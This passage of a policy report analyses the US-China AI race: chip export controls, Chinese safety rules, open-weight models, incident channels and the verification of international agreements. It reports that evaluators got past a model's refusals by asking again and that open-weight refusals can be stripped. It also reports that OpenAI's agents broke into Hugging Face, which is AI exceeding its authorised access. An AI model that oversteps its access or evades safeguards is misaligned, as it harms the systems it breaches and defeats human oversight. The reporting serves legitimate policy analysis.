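- November 2026: Commerce restricts the renting of advanced chips to Chinese companies through data centres in other countries.

The H200 decision was a large concession because it gave China legal access to a chip more than six times as powerful as the H20. US rules rate chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H200 rates about 15,800 and the H20 about 2,400. Nvidia's newest chips remain off limits. On the day of the November rule, Trump defended sales of less advanced chips as "a good thing, not a bad thing", according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote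 access to AI*.

The November rule addresses a gap in the earlier controls, which restricted shipments of chips but not their use over the internet. A Chinese company could rent chips in Malaysia that it couldn't buy. The House of Representatives has passed a bill to extend controls to remote access, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Commerce's rule doesn't depend on that bill because it regulates the export of the physical chips. Exporters now need a licence to send chips to a data centre that will give companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries more than 12 million TPP of computing, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The limit applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones.

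That is about 750 H100 or H200 chips. At 40% of their maximum speed, they would deliver about 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second, so a training run the size of Kimi K2.5's would take

(5.8 × 10^24) ÷ (3 × 10^17) ≈ 1.9 × 10^7 seconds, or about 220 days

Less precise arithmetic might halve that time. A company could still rent smaller batches from unlinked data centres, which would be useful for serving customers or small experiments but awkward for one big training run.

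The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence, so the full effect won't be visible before February 2027.

### Have the controls slowed China?

Chinese developers say they are short of chips. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Qian reports that researchers at Chinese companies have less freedom to try new ideas because computing power is scarce, which also makes it harder to recruit from the United States. In a 2025 survey of large AI computing clusters, Epoch AI found that the United States had about 75% of the total performance and China had 15%, though the survey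 covered only a fraction of the world's clusters.

Smuggled chips and rented computing have made up some of the shortage. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing to Chinese firms, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that banned B300 chips, from one of Nvidia's newest generations, turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom.

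Early signs suggest that tighter enforcement is having an effect. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Z.ai has delayed releases because it has less access to advanced chips, and a Bloomberg report that data centres in the region now have spare capacity. But the November rule can't explain the gap in models that were already on sale. A month before the rule came out, Epoch AI had put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in hacking.

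DeepSeek trained its V3 model cheaply on about 2,000 H800 chips, and people who think the controls have failed usually cite this as evidence. But it also suggests that the controls had some effect, since a shortage of chips forced DeepSeek to be efficient. Its methods have since spread to other developers, including American ones with far more computing power. DeepSeek also used a chip that Nvidia had designed to get around the first set of controls, so its success is weak evidence of how it would have managed under strict ones.

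The more serious objection is that the controls give China a reason to build its own chips. DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's Ascend chips and rewriting its software to run on them. Chinese companies might have done this anyway, since their government has wanted a domestic chip industry for years, but cutting them off from Nvidia guarantees Huawei customers. If Huawei catches up, the United States will have lost chip sales to China as well as its leverage over China.

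Huawei doesn't seem close to catching up. According to Tom's Hardware, its upcoming Ascend 950DT can perform 2 quadrillion low-precision operations per second, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin. The Ascend's memory is about a fifth as fast as Rubin's. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, so it can power many weaker chips, but it also has to manufacture them. Qian considers the supply of advanced chips and memory the binding constraint and expects it to remain so for some time.

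The export controls have probably widened the US lead somewhat and sped up China's search for substitutes. The first effect has probably been larger so far, but the size of both is uncertain. Some controls were in force throughout the period covered by Epoch AI's comparison, so it includes no gap from before the controls to compare with, and the gap during that period rose and fell without a clear trend.

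A wider lead also gives American developers time to work on safety, but doesn't require them to use it that way. A government that wanted export controls to make AI safer would have to pair them with a domestic rule requiring that work.

### What China requires before release

Chinese developers, whom advocates of racing often treat as unregulated, face stricter rules than American ones in one respect. China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require many companies to register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering a chatbot to the public. The requirement covers services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most general-purpose chatbots. Officials can refuse or delay registration, and hundreds of services have been through the process.

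The company must first assess its service or hire someone to do it. A technical standard from February 2024 sets out how. The company writes at least 2,000 test questions and samples at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it shouldn't answer and no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones. These requirements are more specific than anything in the EU's Code.

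However, they mostly concern different risks. The standard lists 31, including subversion of state power, discrimination, breaches of privacy and theft of trade secrets. Its brief instructions on severe risks are that providers should be cautious about AI that could deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and should watch for models being used to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. It sets no test or pass mark for any of these severe risks.

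In September 2025 a government-backed committee published the second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which goes further and discusses loss of control and the misuse of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. But the framework is guidance and sets no penalty for companies that ignore it.

| | China's rules for generative AI | The EU's AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|
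| What triggers the duties | Offering a service to the public in mainland China | Mainly placing a model on the EU market |
| Official clearance before release | Yes, in practice | No |
| Main subject of required tests | Illegal, harmful and politically sensitive content | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation |
| Outside evaluators | Optional | Normally required by the Code |
| Research before release | Excluded | Partly covered |

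Tests of Chinese models suggest that registration does little to prevent the most dangerous uses. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the safeguards of the American models used for comparison. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks in the joint British and American tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused, but UK AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times. But GLM-5.2 seemed harder to trick than earlier Chinese models, so Z.ai may be putting more work into safeguards.

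### What Chinese developers have promised

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI), signed safety commitments organised by the AI Industry Alliance of China, a government-backed group. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for weaknesses before release, protect data and be more open about what their models can do. American companies made similar promises to Biden in 2023. The Chinese commitments don't require companies to set a level of danger at which they would stop.

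Z.ai had also promised in Seoul to publish a framework with such thresholds, but had not done so by June 2026. The closest Chinese equivalent is a detailed framework that Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025. It covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation and loss of control, and sets "red lines" that a model must not cross. Its content resembles the Code's safety chapter. But Shanghai AI Laboratory isn't one of the leading companies, and they don't have to follow its framework.

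The important question for the race models is how careless a Chinese winner would be about catastrophic accidents. In the Future of Life Institute's July safety index, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek scored far below Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but so did xAI. An American victory therefore wouldn't guarantee a more careful developer, since that would depend on which company won.

China's government could also tighten its rules quickly, because it already has a registration system that companies are used to. Adding tests for cyberattack or biological weapons risks would be a smaller step for China than creating the whole system would be for the United States.

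### Open weights and the reach of national rules

China's registration rules apply to services for the Chinese public and don't clearly cover a developer that posts a model's parameters online for foreigners to download. Once the parameters are online, the AI Office or an American agency can do little about the copies. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House's framework reportedly doesn't cover open-source models so far.

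The developer of a closed model can monitor users, screen requests, ban people and fix failed safeguards. Someone running an open-weight model on their own computers can avoid these controls, and can often remove the model's trained refusals. The time open-weight models take to catch up therefore limits how long a restriction on a closed model protects anyone. If they are six months behind in hacking, a rule that keeps a dangerous closed model from criminals gives hospitals and power companies about six months to fix their systems.

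The weaker models are already useful to attackers. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of the network attack in one of ten attempts, although the simulated network had no defenders. UK AISI estimated that an attempt at the same attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5.

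Defenders can use open models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted by The Next Web, considers this overstated, because a criminal group can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. Both effects are real, but the hospital's slowness is a reason to value even a few months' warning.

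Rules for closed models are still useful when other models are released openly, because the most capable models are still closed and American. The US and the EU can therefore regulate the developers that are first to create a new danger. Governments can also regulate companies on their own territory that host open models or build products on them. Such rules would reach most ordinary businesses, but not criminals who run open models on rented servers.

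The problem may shrink if Chinese developers don't release the weights of their best models. Alibaba offers Qwen 4 only through its own service, which lets it monitor users and withdraw the model. European regulators can also restrict that service, as long as Alibaba wants customers in Europe.

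## Attempts to bind all the competitors

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to keep talking about AI, to warn each other of serious incidents and, by the American account, to keep people involved in military decisions. Neither had agreed to limit its developers or let anyone inspect them. National rules can still help with a wider agreement, because a government can't promise to report or restrict activity that it has no legal power to monitor or control.

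### The US-China dialogue

Trump and Xi agreed in Washington in late September to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold further talks. The two governments described the agreement similarly but used different names. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry called the talks the "China-US AI Dialogue", while the White House used the term "super intelligence" and said the leaders had agreed to use it.

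The United States and China also seem to want different things from the talks. Trump rejects global regulation. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that a Chinese spokesman called the dialogue an "important pathway" and said the United Nations should have a central role in governing AI.

It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Bessent held a first conversation about AI during trade talks in New York in September, according to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, gave 27 November as the date of the next conversation, but no known public account confirms that officials met that day. The presidents did discuss AI in Shenzhen on 19 November.

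That meeting produced broad statements. Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump announced "joint guardrails" the next day but gave no details, as WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) noted. When NBC asked him what the minimum safeguards would be, he said he and Xi hadn't gone into definitions, according to *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*.

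VOA found that no written statement from the talks mentions the understanding on military AI, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The understanding also places no limit on how companies train models. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Bessent as saying it had "nothing to do with competition".

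### What an incident channel needs

If an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, Beijing might take this for a deliberate attack. A quick call from Washington could prevent retaliation, but Washington couldn't make the call until it knew about the break-in. When OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, OpenAI identified them as its own four days after Hugging Face had disclosed the breach.

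Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on when to notify each other. The US still has no general federal reporting duty of this kind. Such a duty would help Americans and give their government reliable information to share with China.

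Chinese commentators have raised similar questions. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post from an account linked to Chinese state television, proposed that the November talks settle what counts as a major risk, which incidents each side must report and how quickly, and what happens if a side fails to report. Settling these points would be useful even if the two countries agreed on nothing else.

The channel would give each side some protection against a dangerous misunderstanding. Either side could cheat by keeping quiet about an embarrassing incident, but it would gain little in the race, because the channel doesn't require the other side to slow down.

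### The European and Canadian proposals

The EU hopes that Trump's losses in the midterm elections will make a global pact easier. It failed to persuade him before the vote, according to the Financial Times report that Uuk summarised. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen now sees working with Congress as an opportunity, though she expects it to take time.

Congress can't negotiate a treaty for the president, and any treaty he signed would need the votes of two thirds of senators. Congress could do more in the near term by passing domestic rules that resemble Europe's, which would make a later agreement easier to carry out.

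The name of Canada's proposed Technology Stability Board recalls the Financial Stability Board, which was set up in 2009 to coordinate financial regulators. The members of that body agree on standards, and it reviews whether they follow them, but it cannot legally enforce them. Through a similar board for AI, countries could compare their safety rules and accept each other's tests without waiting for a treaty, though the board would do little about a country that chose to stay out.

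### Amodei's proposal to pace development

Some proposals come from the companies themselves. On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the aim and promised to match that commitment, according to the news agency ANI.

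The first step is the easiest because a company that takes it doesn't have to slow down. Coordination on pace is much harder. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, noting that his company had on its own delayed a model over safety concerns. Trump rejected new guardrails within days. Antitrust law is a further obstacle, as it is for the White House accord.

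Another objection is that a company near the front has a commercial interest in a pause that stops others from catching up. That is a good reason to let someone other than the leading companies set the terms, even if Amodei is right about the danger. His third step would also need China's agreement, because he doesn't want democracies to fall behind China.

### Rules that depend on what rivals do

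A government that doesn't want to bind only its own developers could pass a law whose stricter requirements take effect only when rival countries enforce the same ones. For example, the United States could require moderate testing now and stricter testing once China also enforces the stricter standard.

This would suit the race in the worked example from the section on formal models. In that example, a safety floor of 0.40 in country A alone raised the risk of disaster to 99%, but the same floor in both countries cut it to 55%. Country A could start with a floor of 0.25 and move to 0.40 when B did. That would lower the risk of disaster, but B would gain nothing by joining if it considered a victory by A as bad as a disaster, as the example assumed.

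B would also be tempted to cheat. Under the shared floor, A's leader scores 0.55, and B's leader could win by secretly dropping its precautions and scoring up to 0.70. The stricter duty should therefore apply only while there is evidence that the rival enforces its rule.

Conditional offers can also fail to attract anyone. In 2007 the EU promised to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 20% by 2020, and by 30% if other developed countries made comparable commitments. It never moved to the higher target. The 20% target still bound the EU, which is a good argument for making the unconditional commitment strong enough to be worthwhile alone.

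A second approach is to let developers sell in a market only if they meet equivalent safety standards. The EU's AI Act already does this in part, and the EU could go further by accepting equally strict tests done under another country's rules. A Chinese or American developer would then avoid repeating about a month of testing for Europe. The developer could cheat by passing weak tests at home, or by testing one version and selling another. The offer would also give little incentive to a developer whose customers are nearly all in its own country.

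Governments could also test models together. Britain and the United States already do, and they have tested Chinese open-weight models without needing China's permission. A joint programme with China would give each side better methods for finding dangerous abilities before release. Either side could cheat by submitting a weakened model, or by using what it learned about dangerous abilities to build better weapons. They could limit the weapons risk by starting with tests of whether an agent stays within its instructions, which are less useful to an attacker than tests of whether a model can help make biological weapons.

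### How the Montreal Protocol made staying out expensive

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 controls chemicals that damage the ozone layer, mainly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. It is the best-known case of a treaty that made countries want to join. National rules preceded it, with the United States banning CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. In 1986 the main American industry group backed international limits, partly because it feared that the US government would otherwise regulate American companies alone. Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, tells this history in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991).

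The treaty's trade restrictions made staying out costly. From 1990, members had to stop buying CFCs from non-members, and they later stopped selling CFCs to them and buying products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A non-member that could show it met the treaty's limits could be exempted.

An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose a country saves $5 billion by ignoring the treaty, and would lose $20 billion if every other country joined and stopped this trade with it. If members make up a share m of the world market, staying out costs $20 billion × m. The country should join when

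20 × m > 5, or m > 25%

The economist Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that a country does better outside the treaty until enough others have joined. After that, each new member makes staying out worse for the rest.

The treaty also offered rewards. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 members agreed to create a fund to help them pay for the change. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty.

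The comparison with AI partly holds. A few companies now train the most capable models, just as a few companies made most CFCs. Large CFC producers that already faced rules at home had a reason to want their foreign rivals bound too. Members of an AI agreement could also withhold the best AI chips, for which China still depends on foreign technology.

But the United States already restricts those chips, and no safety promise by China would lift the restrictions. Commerce tightened them three days before the Shenzhen summit. Export controls give a country a reason to join only if joining would ease them. Washington could offer China more chips in return for inspections, but those chips would help China catch up if it later cheated.

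The comparison is weakest on substitutes and military value. Chemical companies could develop and sell substitutes for CFCs, but nobody has a safer product that does everything a frontier model does. CFCs also had little military value, while both governments expect AI to matter a great deal in war. Trump said after the summit that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

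Finally, CFCs leak into the air, where scientists anywhere can measure them, whereas a secret training run releases no such gas. Even with CFCs, detection took years. Emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, began rising after 2012, but researchers didn't report the increase until 2018. A later study traced much of it to eastern China, and the emissions then fell.

### What inspectors would have to show

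An agreement on frontier AI would need evidence of how many advanced chips a country has, where they are, what developers are using them for, and whether the models developers release are the ones they tested.

Very large training runs are hard to hide. Take Epoch AI's rough estimate of 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4, and a chip like the H100 that delivers about 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second in practice. In 90 days, one chip performs about 3.1 × 10^21 operations, so the run would need

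(5 × 10^26) ÷ (3.1 × 10^21) ≈ 160,000 chips

At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, that comes to roughly 225 megawatts, about the output of a small power station. Satellites and electricity records could reveal a site that large. By the same calculation, Kimi K2.5, at 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, would need only about 1,900 chips and 2.6 megawatts, which would fit in an ordinary commercial building. An agreement that relied on satellites might therefore detect a race to build the largest models but miss a competitor about six months behind.

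*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) compares ten ways to detect banned training or hidden data centres. Five, including satellite images, customs data and whistleblowers, need little or no cooperation from the suspected country. Three are inspections of data centres, chip factories and developers, so the country has to let inspectors in. The last two rely on the chips to report where they are or what they are doing.

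A data centre that inspectors know about could still be running something forbidden. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would keep records of the run, and inspectors would check that the records could have produced the snapshots. They wouldn't need to look at every chip. If a forbidden run used 10% of the chips in a data centre, the chance of missing it after checking 44 at random would be

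0.9^44 ≈ 0.01, or 1%

This works only if the snapshots are hard to fake and the inspectors know about all the chips. Shavit presented the scheme as a set of problems for engineers to solve, and existing chips weren't designed for it.

A developer can give inspectors a digital fingerprint of a tested model's parameters, so that they can later check whether the model in use is the same one. This is feasible today if they have access to both. A match doesn't show that the tests were good, or that the model won't become more dangerous when the developer gives it better tools.

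*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concludes that states could eventually check compliance in six largely independent ways. One uses security features in the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. A state trying to cheat would have to defeat all six. Much of the hardware still needs development. For now, governments could count chips, inspect declared data centres and protect whistleblowers, if they agreed to.

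### Would a major power accept inspection?

Sceptics doubt that the United States and China will agree. Inspectors checking how a model was trained could also learn secrets worth billions of dollars or useful to an army. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. He thinks China is close enough behind the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

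China also has reason to distrust limits that could preserve an American lead. According to Global Times, the Chinese trade scholar Cui Fan thinks Washington wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. The same newspaper dismissed three-way nuclear arms talks as unfair because China's arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones. Beijing could make the same objection to a cap on AI that left the United States ahead.

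Promises without inspection can do more harm than good. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no system for checking compliance, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme after signing it. The understanding on military AI also has no such system, though it is much less ambitious.

The best reply is that nuclear rivals didn't start with inspections either. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1972 they agreed to limit some nuclear weapons and relied mostly on satellites to check compliance. They didn't sign a treaty that let inspectors visit each other's missile sites until 1987. Small agreements gave officials on both sides experience of working together, and later agreements were more demanding.

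But that took 24 years, and the two sides were limiting missiles that satellites could count. If AI keeps advancing at its present pace, a similar schedule would be far too slow. The hotline is still worth having because it could stop an accident from turning into a conflict. It would also show fairly soon whether either government is willing to tell the other something embarrassing. According to The Straits Times, Trump and Xi were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, where they could at least agree on what counts as an incident.
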